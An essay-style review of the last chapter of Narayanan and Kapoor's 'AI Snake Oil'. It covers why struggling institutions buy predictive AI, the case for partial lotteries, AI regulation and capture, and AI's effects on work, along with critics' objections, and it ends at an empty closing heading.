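# The Final Chapter of "AI Snake Oil" on Institutions, Regulation and Two Futures

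## The book and what its last chapter sets out to do

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains to general readers which uses of artificial intelligence work, which don't, and why people keep buying AI that doesn't work. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate in computer science there when the book came out, and had earlier built AI tools for content moderation as an engineer at Facebook. Most of the book covers the technology and the claims people make about it. The eighth and last chapter, "Where Do We Go from Here?", discusses the organisations that buy AI and what they, governments and the public might do differently.

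### From a talk to a paperback

The book grew out of a talk that Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019. One target of his slides was a hiring product whose makers claimed to assess personality and job suitability from the body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, regardless of what the candidate said. Narayanan called it "an elaborate random number generator" in *How to recognize AI snake oil*. He put the slides online on 19 November, and they were downloaded tens of thousands of times. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, according to *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, a post on the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough to write a book.

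In the autumn of 2020, Narayanan and the sociologist Matt Salganik taught a course at Princeton called "Limits to Prediction", and Kapoor took it. The class asked whether everything becomes predictable given enough data. In almost every area of social life they looked at, from children's school results to geopolitical events, forecasters had run into strong limits, and the choice of method made little difference. Civil war prediction seemed to be an exception. Political scientists had reported, in papers with hundreds of citations, that AI far outperformed older statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed this. Once they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than twenty-year-old ones. Much of the later book deals with the same two problems, prediction tasks where new tools don't help and experts who take reported successes on trust.

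Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor began writing the book in mid-2022, submitted the final manuscript in January 2024 and finished the proofs that May. Princeton University Press published the hardcover on 24 September 2024, and it sold about 8,000 copies in roughly its first week. In AI as Normal Technology's *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, they say they asked whether each paragraph would still be relevant in five years. Less than half that time has passed since publication, but the book describes the technology as it stood in the first months of 2024 at the latest.

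The paperback followed on 23 September 2025 with a new preface and epilogue. One sceptical reader's web notes, *AI_SNAKE_OIL* (2026), quote the preface at some length. In it the authors say they use generative AI heavily, especially for programming, and find it hard to imagine going back to writing code without it. They also warn that the pitfalls have become harder to avoid as the products have become more capable and numerous. The writer of the notes reads the preface as "a glowing endorsement", although the authors profess caution.

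The ten-page epilogue comes directly after chapter 8. The chapter runs from page 258 to page 290 in both editions, so the authors seem to have left its argument unchanged and put their later thoughts in the epilogue. They reconsidered the future more fully elsewhere. In a September 2025 note added to AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (2024), they describe the book as an attempt to understand AI's present and near-term effects, and their next project, also called "AI as Normal Technology", as a framework for thinking about later effects.

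### One label for two technologies

Snake oil was a cure-all that travelling salesmen sold in North America around the turn of the twentieth century. It was useless at best and harmful at worst. The authors' definition of AI snake oil has softened a little since their 2019 slides, which said that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work". The book's second page defines it as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", and the authors' online summary describes applications that do not, "and perhaps cannot", work. The words "as advertised" mean that a program which does something, but nothing like what the seller claims, still counts as snake oil. They also exclude AI that does harm by working well. The authors' standard example is face recognition for mass surveillance, which they criticise on other grounds.

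*AI Snake Oil* argues that sellers can keep the gap hidden partly because "AI" is one word for loosely related technologies. It asks the reader to imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, buses and spacecraft. People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, with one side thinking of bikes and the other of trucks, and fraudsters profit from the confusion. Most of the book's verdicts depend on distinguishing between two of the technologies called AI.

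*AI Snake Oil* uses the term "predictive AI" for AI that organisations use to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes. One of its examples comes from Medicare, the American state-subsidised health insurance for people over 65, where providers use such software to estimate how long a patient will need care. In one case, the software predicted that an 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave after seventeen days. By then she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments still stopped. Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. A familiar example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes answers to what users type.

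*AI Snake Oil* rejects most predictive AI on the grounds that its worst faults will persist however much the software improves. The book describes three defendants awaiting trial who match on everything the risk-scoring tool records (age, past offences and relatives with criminal histories). One is deeply remorseful, one was wrongfully arrested, and one is eager to finish the crime, but all three get the same score. A bigger database would not obviously help, since nobody has a good way to record these differences. In a Polish scholarly review, *Sztuczna inteligencja jako olej z węża, prognozowanie przeszłości*, Żulicki (2025) states the argument more generally, saying that people make their own choices and social life is full of shocks that no model can predict, so neither better statistical methods nor more data will improve forecasts about individuals by much.

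*AI Snake Oil* argues that even accurate predictions can make bad rules for decisions, because people respond to the rules. The designers of one kidney-transplant system meant to give priority to the patients with the longest expected survival after surgery. That would have given people whose kidneys failed young a better chance of a transplant, weakening patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. Patients and doctors had a say in the design, someone noticed the problem, and the planners dropped the idea. The book also argues that organisations buy predictive AI for its efficiency, which comes from removing the people who could otherwise have answered for a decision.

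The economist Jason Furman thinks this argument is unfair. In a November 2024 Goodreads review, he objects that *AI Snake Oil* criticises bail algorithms without comparing them with human judges, who also do badly because they are short of time and information. He adds that a forecast can be far from perfect and still beat a coin toss. The book does say that the evidence puts these tools only slightly ahead of random guessing, but that doesn't show whether they do better than judges. Furman has a point, because if the software can't detect remorse and bad luck, a judge will often struggle to detect them in a few minutes too. The limits of prediction therefore can't by themselves show that judges do better. His objection doesn't answer the book's complaint about accountability, which would apply even to an accurate tool.

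The authors are broadly positive about generative AI in the long run. They call its progress "genuine and remarkable" but the products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. The AI as Normal Technology post calls it useful to essentially every knowledge worker and compares its arrival to everyone in the world being handed a free buzzsaw at once. Most of the harms they list, including fluent falsehoods, deepfakes (synthetic images or recordings of real people) and the use of artists' work without payment, come from how companies built and released the systems and how people used them. Better research and regulation could reduce such harms, but no regulator can fix the basic problem with predictive AI, which is that a stranger's future can't be known. Żulicki paraphrases the contrast by saying that predictive AI is dangerous because it does not work, while generative AI is dangerous because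 it does.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, concludes that *AI Snake Oil* is two books in one and that the title describes only the first. He finds the second surprisingly bullish. The authors expect one branch of AI to last and to do considerable good, so the last chapter is not a case against AI as such.

### Supply in chapter 7, demand in chapter 8

Chapter 7, "Why Do Myths about AI Persist?", forms a pair with the final chapter and covers the supply of snake oil. Companies have little incentive to be open about how their products perform. Researchers publish results that others cannot reproduce, often because of leakage, which means testing a model on data it was trained on. News organisations under commercial pressure repeat the claims, and public figures exaggerate them. The authors argue that when an AI product is hard to understand, it is usually because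 the company has closed it to scrutiny, not because AI is mysterious by nature. The chapter ends with the cognitive biases that make people receptive to hype, which affect buyers as much as sellers.

Chapter 8 is about the demand for AI that doesn't work. Exposing false claims, as the first seven chapters do, is only part of the remedy, because an organisation with its own reasons for wanting a quick fix will keep looking for one after a vendor has been discredited. *AI Snake Oil* sums this up as "broken AI is appealing to broken institutions", which explains why a book by two computer scientists ends with school budgets, admissions and labour.

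The chapter begins with about three pages that have no subheading. They may include a passage on the early internet that two reviewers mention. Furman cites the authors' point that public money, including funds from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, paid for the early internet before it was privatised in the 1990s. Edward Ongweso Jr., in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, refers to a single line about DARPA's role. Neither reviewer gives a page or chapter, so placing the passage here is a guess.

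The history is familiar. In an interview with Laczó (2022), *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, the writer Ben Tarnoff describes the internet as a publicly funded and managed project that came out of Pentagon research and passed to the private sector. The authors' purpose in retelling this history is less clear. Furman reads the passage as nostalgia for public provision, and replies that hardly anyone could use the internet before privatisation and that it was not much use to those who could. The passage can also be read as a precedent, showing that people once decided who would own and run a major technology and could have decided otherwise. That reading fits better with the authors' own summary of chapter 8, where they write that "we have the agency to determine which path we end up on". Most of Furman's reply also doesn't apply to it, because privatisation was a decision even if it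 was a good one.

The first headed part, which starts on page 261, is about broken institutions. The authors use this term for organisations, often short of money or overloaded, that cannot do their job well and turn to AI as a quick fix. Madhavan (2025), in *The Fine Print on AI*, picks out underfunded public schools as an example. The next part, "Embracing Randomness", proposes partial lotteries, in which a university or funder screens out unqualified applicants and then draws at random among the rest.

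Regulation gets eight pages, more than any other subject before the closing stories. The authors reject what they call a false dichotomy and, in Ongweso's summary, support regulation as a way to advance responsible innovation. They then discuss its limits, including regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The next five pages, on the future of work, discuss how AI affects jobs.

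The last ten pages or so, nearly a third of the chapter, are fiction. The authors imagine two children born in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and follow each through a different society. In Kai's world, governments treat AI as a powerful menace and ban children from using it. The bans don't fully work, and technology companies profit from children's growing dependence. In Maya's world, AI has become ordinary, people know its limits, and institutions have reformed rather than automate. Near the end of Maya's story, on page 289, the authors say in their own voice that they are "not okay" with letting those who now run AI decide its future.

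## Why failing institutions buy AI, and the case for lotteries

Narayanan's usual example of a broken institution is a hiring department. A company advertises one job and gets several hundred applications, perhaps a thousand, and nobody has time to read them all. A vendor offers software to sort them cheaply and, supposedly, more fairly than people would. WBUR (2024) played a promotional video in which Kevin Parker, chief executive of the video-interview company HireVue, promised every candidate an interview that would be "consistent, fair, and based on objective criteria". The department buys the software and soon has a shortlist of ten.

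That shortlist is useful to the department even if the scores are meaningless. In his and Kapoor's September 2024 interview with Tech Policy Press, Narayanan applied his "random number generator" label to many hiring tools, but said they still shrink the pile of applicants and give staff an excuse for shrinking it. In CXOTalk's *AI Snake Oil Exposed*, an interview for business executives, he added that buyers often half know the product won't live up to the hype and put their doubts aside. Employers still have too many applicants for each job. The problem may get worse because applicants now use AI to apply for far more jobs, which gives employers a reason to automate further.

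The promised savings can also disappear. Vendors sell the software as a way to automate decisions, Narayanan told CXOTalk, but when it makes mistakes, they point to fine print requiring that a person always be involved. An employer that follows that requirement has to pay for the staff it hoped to do without.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an insider's account as evidence that hiring tools predict nothing. A former researcher at one hiring company told Narayanan in 2019 that people there knew the tool wasn't very effective, and that the company had suppressed attempts to investigate its accuracy. Two leading vendors, HireVue and Pymetrics, commissioned outside audits, but the auditors could examine only whether the software was biased by race or gender, not whether it worked. A tool that scored candidates at random would easily pass such an audit. In an April 2025 talk at MIT, Narayanan described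 a journalist who uploaded copies of the same video to a hiring tool and got a radically different score after digitally adding a bookshelf to the background.

All this is good reason to distrust the products, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. Software that rewards bookshelves isn't random, and in principle it could also pick up something useful. Vendors could settle the matter by publishing how well their scores match later job performance. As far as the authors knew in 2024, no hiring automation company had published a peer-reviewed validation of its predictions or let an outside researcher test them.

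### Schools, colleges and the press

The final chapter makes the same argument about schools. When chatbots began writing students' homework, overworked teachers had no time to redesign their courses and exams, so they turned to software marketed as able to detect AI-written text. The authors say these detectors don't work and have led to many false accusations. Narayanan said at MIT that they are more likely to flag non-native English speakers. At Princeton, which has the resources to rework its teaching, the authors encourage their students to use AI. The contrast fits their theory, though it is only one university's experience.

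In another of Narayanan's cases, the software may work well. Some colleges use AI to predict which students are likely to drop out, so that staff can help them. Narayanan told CXOTalk about a college under financial pressure that tried to use such predictions to persuade struggling freshmen to leave at the start of the term, before they counted in its enrolment figures. The aim was to make its graduation rate look better, and a more accurate model would only have helped the college find more students to push out.

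Kapoor and Narayanan extend the argument to misinformation. Most people discuss AI-written falsehoods as a technical problem, and governments have asked companies to watermark AI output with a hidden signal that identifies it. Kapoor told Tech Policy Press that anyone trying to deceive can easily get round most watermarks. Narayanan argued that the deeper problem is the public's loss of trust in the press, which is supposed to help people sort truth from falsehood. If Narayanan is right, even a perfect watermark wouldn't help much, because readers who distrust newspapers would have no better way of deciding what to believe. But he gave no evidence for how much of the problem comes from lost trust and how much from the supply of falsehoods. Kapoor accepted that some harms, such as deepfake pornography, do stem from AI and call for rules aimed at it.

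The word "broken" covers very different situations in these examples. The teachers lacked time and the college lacked money, but a company with a thousand applicants for one job may be thriving. Narayanan also describes technology chiefs at large firms who relabel ordinary automation as "AI agents" because investors want to see a return on the firms' AI spending. Those firms have money, but investors reward them for appearing to use AI. Kapoor said social media companies aren't fooled by AI, since they build much of it themselves and decide deliberately where to use it. The theory works best for organisations that have to make more decisions than they can make well. If "broken" meant any organisation that buys a bad product, the theory would be true by definition.

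### Screening, then drawing lots

If too much ranking creates the demand for ranking software, one remedy is a partial lottery, which screens out unqualified applicants and then chooses among the rest at random. Narayanan recommends partial lotteries for hiring, along with other reforms such as giving candidates a paid project of two weeks or a month. Princeton University's *AI Snake Oil Exercises and discussion prompts* (2024), which the book's authors wrote for teachers, asks students how they would feel if a partial lottery decided their college application, their grant proposal or "another valuable opportunity".

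One reason for the proposal is the cost of competing. When a university ranks applicants finely, any small improvement might win a place, so families keep paying for tutors, activities and polished essays. In an April 2025 Goodreads review, Ali describes the proposal's aim as stopping an arms race in which the wealthy put more and more resources into securing their spots. Under a partial lottery, an applicant who is safely above the cutoff gains nothing by spending more.

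The other reason is that fine distinctions between qualified people may be mostly noise. Narayanan told CXOTalk that differences in competence explain only a small part of job performance. Much of the rest depends on things nobody can know when hiring, such as whether the new employee will get on with a particular manager. He called ranking applicants beyond a basic check "just an exercise in fooling ourselves".

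Furman calls the admissions proposal irrelevant to AI. He's right in that it would make just as much sense if computers didn't exist. But a university that no longer needs to rank 20,000 applicants has less use for software that claims to rank them, so the proposal belongs in the book if the authors are right about demand.

Critics disagree about how far the authors would take lotteries. Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, writes that they want to replace prediction with lotteries, and asks readers to imagine a parole board drawing prisoners' names from a hat. Furman says they wouldn't extend the idea to bail. Furman's reading fits the authors' examples much better. There are more qualified applicants than there are jobs, college places and grants, but a court doesn't have a fixed number of releases to hand out through parole or bail. A lottery also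 wouldn't resolve Narayanan's complaint about criminal justice. He told the MIT audience that society shouldn't easily accept deciding someone's fate from a predicted crime instead of a finding of guilt.

### How much can anyone predict?

The case for lotteries depends on how badly prediction works, and the book relies on two well-known examples. One is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Narayanan's co-teacher Salganik and colleagues ran with data from a long-running American study of children and their families. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and the family's material hardship. Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*, reports the results as R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes,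 only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

The other example is COMPAS, a commercial program that uses 137 questions to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it in 2016. When comparing a defendant who was later arrested with one who wasn't, COMPAS gave the higher risk score to the one who was arrested 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It did no better than a formula that used only age and past offences, or than people with no expertise.

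*AI Snake Oil* compares both results to a coin flip, and Collins thinks this throws away useful information. Suppose a college wants to help the tenth of its students who need it most. If it picks a tenth of its students at random, it will reach 10% of them, but with a model whose R-squared is 0.2, it would reach nearly 30%. Collins also points out that three of the four outcomes with an R-squared of 0.05 were yes-or-no questions, for which R-squared tends to be low even when a model ranks people fairly well. A coin flip is also a poor comparison for school grades, because a model can be wrong about nearly every child's exact grade and still help a college find the students likely to struggle.

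### Human judgment and simple rules

Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argues that prediction is unavoidable. Someone has to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed or which of several hundred applicants gets the job, and refusing to predict only makes the decision arbitrary. He counts any fixed set of steps as an algorithm, even one on paper. A graduate school could score each applicant out of ten for qualities such as grades, research experience and writing, weight grades at 25% and likability at 15%, and admit the people with the highest totals. He says decades of research show that such formulas consistently beat the "holistic" judgment of people who trust their intuition. They are also quicker. More than 260,000 people sought asylum in Canada in 2023, and the government takes about four years to decide a claim.

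Furman extends his complaint about bail to hiring. The book objects that applicants can fool hiring software with their clothes or vocabulary. Furman replies that they can fool human interviewers in the same way, and he suspects more easily. A friend of Inzlicht's with perfect eyesight wore fake glasses to a job interview to look older and cleverer. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the book can't show that an employer should drop a faulty tool unless it considers what the employer would do instead. But that comparison has to involve the actual product, and research on simple, tested formulas doesn't show that a secret formula for scoring facial expressions beats an interviewer.

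Narayanan and Inzlicht also disagree about how easily algorithms can be corrected. Inzlicht cites a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American healthcare program underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used past spending as a measure of need. The researchers changed the measure and removed most of the bias, which would be much harder to do with thousands of doctors. Narayanan accepted at MIT that this can work in theory. In practice, he said, companies often keep their criminal justice software secret, and nobody had changed COMPAS in the decade or so since ProPublica investigated it.

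Narayanan told the MIT audience that when a powerful body makes decisions about a person, it has to justify that power, even if its predictions are much better than today's. But in the CXOTalk interview he accepted that banks must estimate credit risk or go out of business, and that tax authorities can reasonably use AI to choose whom to audit, because an audit punishes only people who have cheated. This position is milder than the book's verdict on predictive AI, and much milder than the "outright abandonment" Inzlicht attributes to the authors.

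AI Snake Oil uses the two-factor formula to criticise COMPAS but largely passes over an alternative that Collins offers. If age and past offences predict as well as 137 secret questions, a court could adopt the short formula, publish it and pay nothing. Publishing it would also force a decision about fairness. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Collins replies that some such gap is inevitable if a high score is equally reliable for both groups but their rearrest rates differ. Lawmakers would have to choose which kind of equality they want, and a simple rule would let them debate that choice openly and then apply it.

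A transparent rule is a good answer to secrecy and high prices. It doesn't deal with Narayanan's objection to jailing people for predicted crimes, and it would work less well in college admissions. Defendants can't change their age or their record, but applicants who know that a published formula gives 25% to grades and 15% to likability will spend their money accordingly, which could make the competition for places fiercer.

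### What a lottery costs

In a footnote, Inzlicht also objects that the authors must believe somebody can predict something, because they would screen applicants before the draw. They do, but that doesn't mean anyone can predict much about the applicants who pass. Collins gives a useful example. Students' marks average 65 out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15, and a model predicts them with an R-squared of 0.2. The correlation between predicted and actual marks is therefore about 0.45. If both follow a bell curve, the tenth of students the model ranks highest will average about 77.

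The same assumptions give the results of a lottery. In each row below, a college admits a tenth of its applicants.

| How the college chooses | Average mark of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Takes the top-ranked tenth | 77 |
| Draws lots among the top-ranked fifth | 74 |
| Draws lots among the top-ranked half | 70 |
| Draws lots among everyone | 65 |

Drawing from the top half therefore lowers the average result by between six and seven marks. If the ranking contains any information, Narayanan can't be quite right that partial lotteries in hiring wouldn't lower the quality of those selected, as he told CXOTalk. He is closer to the truth about how noisy such rankings are. Within the top half, the model's score accounts for only about 8% of the remaining differences in marks, and a student drawn at random from that half would outscore one from the top tenth more than a third of the time. For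 an outcome with an R-squared of 0.05, the draw would lower the average by about three marks.

A college would have to weigh those marks against what families spend on the competition, what it pays its own staff to read and rank applications, and the advantage that ranking gives to people who can buy a better application. Nobody has measured all of these in the same units. How far the average falls also depends heavily on where the college sets the bar, which is a difficulty for the proposal. A high bar keeps the average up but leaves applicants competing to clear it, while lowering the bar reduces that competition but gives up more of the information ranking could provide.

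### Where institutions have drawn lots

Research funders have gone furthest with the idea. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Reviewers check only whether a proposal is suitable and workable, and the council draws the winners from those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't choose between borderline proposals. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial in which every small-grant application that met its quality standard went into a draw.

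Liu and colleagues surveyed New Zealand applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). They found that 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant. Past winners liked the idea more than losers did. Most applicants said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their proposals, which is evidence against the claim that lotteries curb wasteful competition. Researchers still have to write a full proposal to enter the draw, so a funder that wants to save them time probably has to ask for shorter proposals too. The survey didn't measure whether the winning projects produced good research.

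Universities' experience with lotteries is less encouraging. *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries* (Zwick, 2021) describes how the University of Illinois used a lottery to fill part of its liberal arts class in 1970. The lottery rejected more than 800 applicants, some of them top students, and the public outrage was so great that the university cancelled the results and admitted them all. One mother complained that the family hadn't known there would be a lottery, so some of the anger may have come from surprise. The book's discussion questions include how people would feel if lotteries were normal. Still, the first universities to adopt them will have to deal with applicants who aren't used to them.

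Zwick, a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, has a more basic objection. Supporters praise lotteries for treating everyone equally, she argues, but then add minimum scores, extra weight for some applicants and guaranteed places for others, until the lottery starts to resemble the system it was meant to replace. She borrows a test from the political scientist Peter Stone, who says a lottery is fair only when there are no relevant differences between the claimants. A very high minimum score might satisfy him, but it would not widen access. When Zwick simulated a lottery among selective-college applicants whose test scores were in the top tenth, only 2.5% of the resulting class came from underrepresented ethnic groups, and 6.6% from the poorer half of the social scale.

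Lower thresholds don't reliably help either. Zwick compares three studies of lotteries with moderate thresholds. Her own study found a modest gain in ethnic diversity, the other two found none, and all three raised concerns about the academic quality of the class. In *What If We Leave It Up to Chance?*, Baker and Bastedo (2021) simulated lotteries at selective colleges and looked at race, gender and income. Inside Higher Ed reports that they concluded lotteries "do not appear to produce more-equitable outcomes".

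These results are strong evidence against using lotteries to increase diversity. They are a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, which is mainly meant to reduce competition and end the pretense that fine-grained rankings mean much. Zwick also doubts that a lottery would reduce competition, since applicants would still struggle to qualify for it and might then lose the draw. None of the simulations she cites measured how much time or money applicants would spend under a lottery. Fewer than 100 American colleges accept under a quarter of their applicants, so even successful admissions reform would affect only a small part of higher education.

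## Regulation, work and who should steer AI

Partial lotteries might reduce the demand for ranking software, but they would not help a patient whose insurance payments stop because of a faulty prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor look to the law for cases like hers. They believe a country can regulate AI and still benefit from it. *AI is Everywhere* (Khan, 2025) describes the same attitude in their treatment of social media, where they see regulation as neither a panacea nor "an innovation-destroying monster".

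### Rules that change what pays

Narayanan told Tech Policy Press in 2024 that he and Kapoor were "definitely not anti-regulation", but that lawmakers should think about how a rule shapes companies' incentives. One of the book's case studies is American copyright law, which protects a platform from lawsuits over its users' uploads if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. The law led YouTube to build software that scans videos for copyrighted content. YouTube now responds much more readily to copyright holders, who can sue it, than to ordinary users whose lawful videos the software has removed.

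Kapoor's example was the American law on children's privacy online. Platforms that admit children under 13 take on extra duties, so most ban them. The children join anyway by lying about their age, and nobody builds a version that is safe for them. Both examples concern social media, but they suggest that it is useful to ask who will be able to enforce any AI rule. A rejected job applicant who never learns that software scored her is in a much weaker position to do so than a record company.

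Some of the proposals in "AI Snake Oil" require no new law. Selling a product with false claims is already illegal in the United States, and even Furman, who calls the book's recommendations "deeply misguided" overall, thinks enforcing the laws on deception is sensible. The main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. On 25 September 2024, the day after the book came out, the FTC announced cases against five companies over their use of AI or their claims about it. One was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000.

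*Exercises and discussion prompts* asks students which exaggerations the FTC can pursue and where its authority ends. Deception law mostly deals with what a seller claims, so a vendor can avoid trouble by promising less. It also wouldn't stop a college from using an accurate model to push out struggling freshmen. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, another of the five companies, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews in bulk. It did so partly on the grounds that the order burdened AI innovation. That reasoning assumes a choice between regulation and innovation, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

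### How regulators lose their independence

Narayanan and Kapoor define regulatory capture by its causes. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, they describe captured regulators as "either misinformed or lack[ing] the resources and funding to function independently" of the companies. An agency that can't afford engineers to test a model has to ask the company how it works, and the company chooses what to tell the agency. By this definition a captured regulator is itself a broken institution, and the obvious remedies are money, technical staff and access to information.

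Licensing is one form of regulation that a company can both support and benefit from. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licensing in their newsletter the following month, partly because it would concentrate the industry further. A university laboratory may not be able to pay for the tests and lawyers that a licence requires, as a large company can. The agency would also have to learn what a safe model looks like, probably from companies that already had licences. In a December 2024 Goodreads review of the book, Vinayak Hegde lists both regulatory capture and rules that favour established companies as dangers.

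Giving regulators more money and expertise won't help much if the government wants what the companies want. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a paper accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, describes large AI companies and governments as "coalescing forces" and calls for people to treat the result as an emergency. The Rytr decision is closer to this problem than to the one defined in *AI Snake Oil*. The FTC had already investigated the company and obtained an order, so a shortage of information or staff probably doesn't explain why it changed its mind. Better-funded regulators would still be useful, but they also need some protection from the politicians who appoint them.

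### Who bears the cost at work

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about people whose jobs AI changes and people who do the work of building it. According to Hegde's summary, the book expects software to displace some workers and make others more productive, so employers hire fewer people. Those who remain have less bargaining power, and employers keep much of the gain. On this account, wages and conditions can get worse without mass layoffs.

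Data annotators help build AI by labelling examples and reviewing models' output, often including violent or hateful material, for very low pay. *AI Snake Oil* calls this labour exploitation AI's greatest tangible risk, according to The New Republic. It says many annotation firms recruit prisoners, people in refugee camps and people in collapsing economies. It also contrasts OpenAI's Kenyan annotators, who earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, with the company's engineers, who earned nearly a million dollars a year.

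Furman calls that contrast "pure demagoguery". He says the annotators' jobs should be compared with the other jobs open to them, and that providing work to people who struggle to find it could be a good thing. He's right that a Kenyan worker wouldn't gain if the job disappeared. But when workers have little bargaining power, a job can be better than the alternatives and still pay far less than the employer could afford. His argument is also much weaker for prisoners, who may not be free to refuse the work.

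The main remedy in "AI Snake Oil" is a new labour movement. The book notes that the Industrial Revolution led to decades of terrible working conditions, and that the modern labour movement grew up in response. Edward Ongweso Jr., in The New Republic, objects that this is hardly a detailed plan, and that it offers little to refugees or to workers in countries where organising is illegal. A labour movement would probably work better for office staff in rich countries, who can already join unions, than for annotators. Khan reports that, a few pages before the final chapter, the book also proposes taxing AI to fund the arts, since companies trained their models on artists' work without paying for it.

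By August 2026, Narayanan was describing a different risk. He compared work to a sandwich whose bun is growing while the meat shrinks, according to *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The meat is the task itself, which AI can increasingly do, and the bun is the work of supervising and checking it. The total amount of work can even grow. For example, if lawyers on one side of a case use AI to produce more arguments, the other side has to answer them.

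Narayanan worries that people will keep their jobs but be left with what he calls "janitorial work". Software would do most of the thinking, and a person would take the blame when it went wrong. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan also used the term "moral crumple zone", from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The worker is nominally in charge but can't see or change enough of the system to prevent the failure. Narayanan thinks companies can avoid this by designing their systems differently. His preferred model is a crane, which does the lifting while its operator decides where the beam goes.

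American employment figures for late 2026 don't show mass job losses. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though people laid off from jobs such as marketing assistant are unlikely to get that work.

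These figures are a poor test of the book's argument, because layoff counts leave out jobs that employers decided not to advertise. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the stall in hiring, but it could have many other causes. The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether people who still have jobs are doing more checking and taking more of the blame. To test the argument, researchers would need to track wages, hiring and daily tasks in the occupations that use AI most.

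### Too hostile to business, or too gentle?

Boulter (2026) predicts in *Review of AI Snake Oil* that readers' verdicts will depend heavily on what they think of contemporary capitalism. Furman's and Ongweso's responses support this prediction. Furman finds the book's proposals too hostile to business, while Ongweso finds them far too mild.

Furman thinks scepticism of capitalism leads the authors to positions they can't defend. He says they are nostalgic for public provision, non-profits and small companies, and forget that large AI companies made the major breakthroughs. His example is their praise for Mastodon, a social network of many independently run servers, which he finds far less usable than X and which they admit may not be able to grow. He also disputes their claim that companies chasing profits won't pay for research into how AI works. He argues that a rich company with a long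 time horizon will pay for it if understanding its models gives it an advantage over its rivals.

This is a fair criticism of some of the book's examples but a less convincing one of the policies. Laws against deception, competition policy and collective bargaining are ordinary features of capitalist economies, and Furman himself supports laws against deception. A company's record of invention also doesn't determine who should make the rules for its products. Drug companies discover most new medicines, for example, but few people think those companies should also approve them.

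Ongweso complains that Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether AI works when they should ask who controls it and for what purpose. He says their history of AI plays down the role of the military, which paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958. He thinks this leads them to treat buying bad AI as a mistake that better-informed buyers would stop making. But police departments, border agencies and armies may be getting what they want from it. Software that sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods and makes the decision look neutral can be useful to a police department even if its predictions are worthless. An organisation like that isn't broken in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and better information wouldn't change what it buys.

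Ongweso has found a real gap in the theory of broken institutions. Regulation can fill part of it, because a ban applies whether or not the buyer has been fooled. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. But the act exempts military uses, so it doesn't help with some of the institutions that worry Ongweso most. He also wants to know how society should fund AI, distribute computing power and decide who owns the technology. *AI Snake Oil* argues that AI's future shouldn't be left to "the people currently in charge" alone, but its proposals leave the ownership of the large AI companies mostly as it is.

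Reviewers who like that refusal tend to like the book's politics. Elizabeth Quill, in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, quotes it with approval and says the authors bring a clear point of view. She reports their belief that society has been too deferential to the technology industry and that better regulation is needed. Paul Ohm, in Jotwell, calls the refusal the book's main takeaway.

Narayanan and Kapoor have answered some of this in interviews. Kapoor told Tech Policy Press that one of the book's peer reviewers criticised them for being optimistic about AI's future. His answer was that ordinary people, and not only experts in Princeton or Washington, can still influence how AI develops, and that communities have already resisted harmful uses of it. Narayanan told Lichtenberg that technology has generally led to good outcomes, but only because many people worried about the dangers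 and governments regulated in time. That is a good reply to the charge that they are hostile to progress, but it doesn't address Ongweso's doubt that worry and ordinary regulation are enough when the government is itself a customer.

### From snake oil to normal technology

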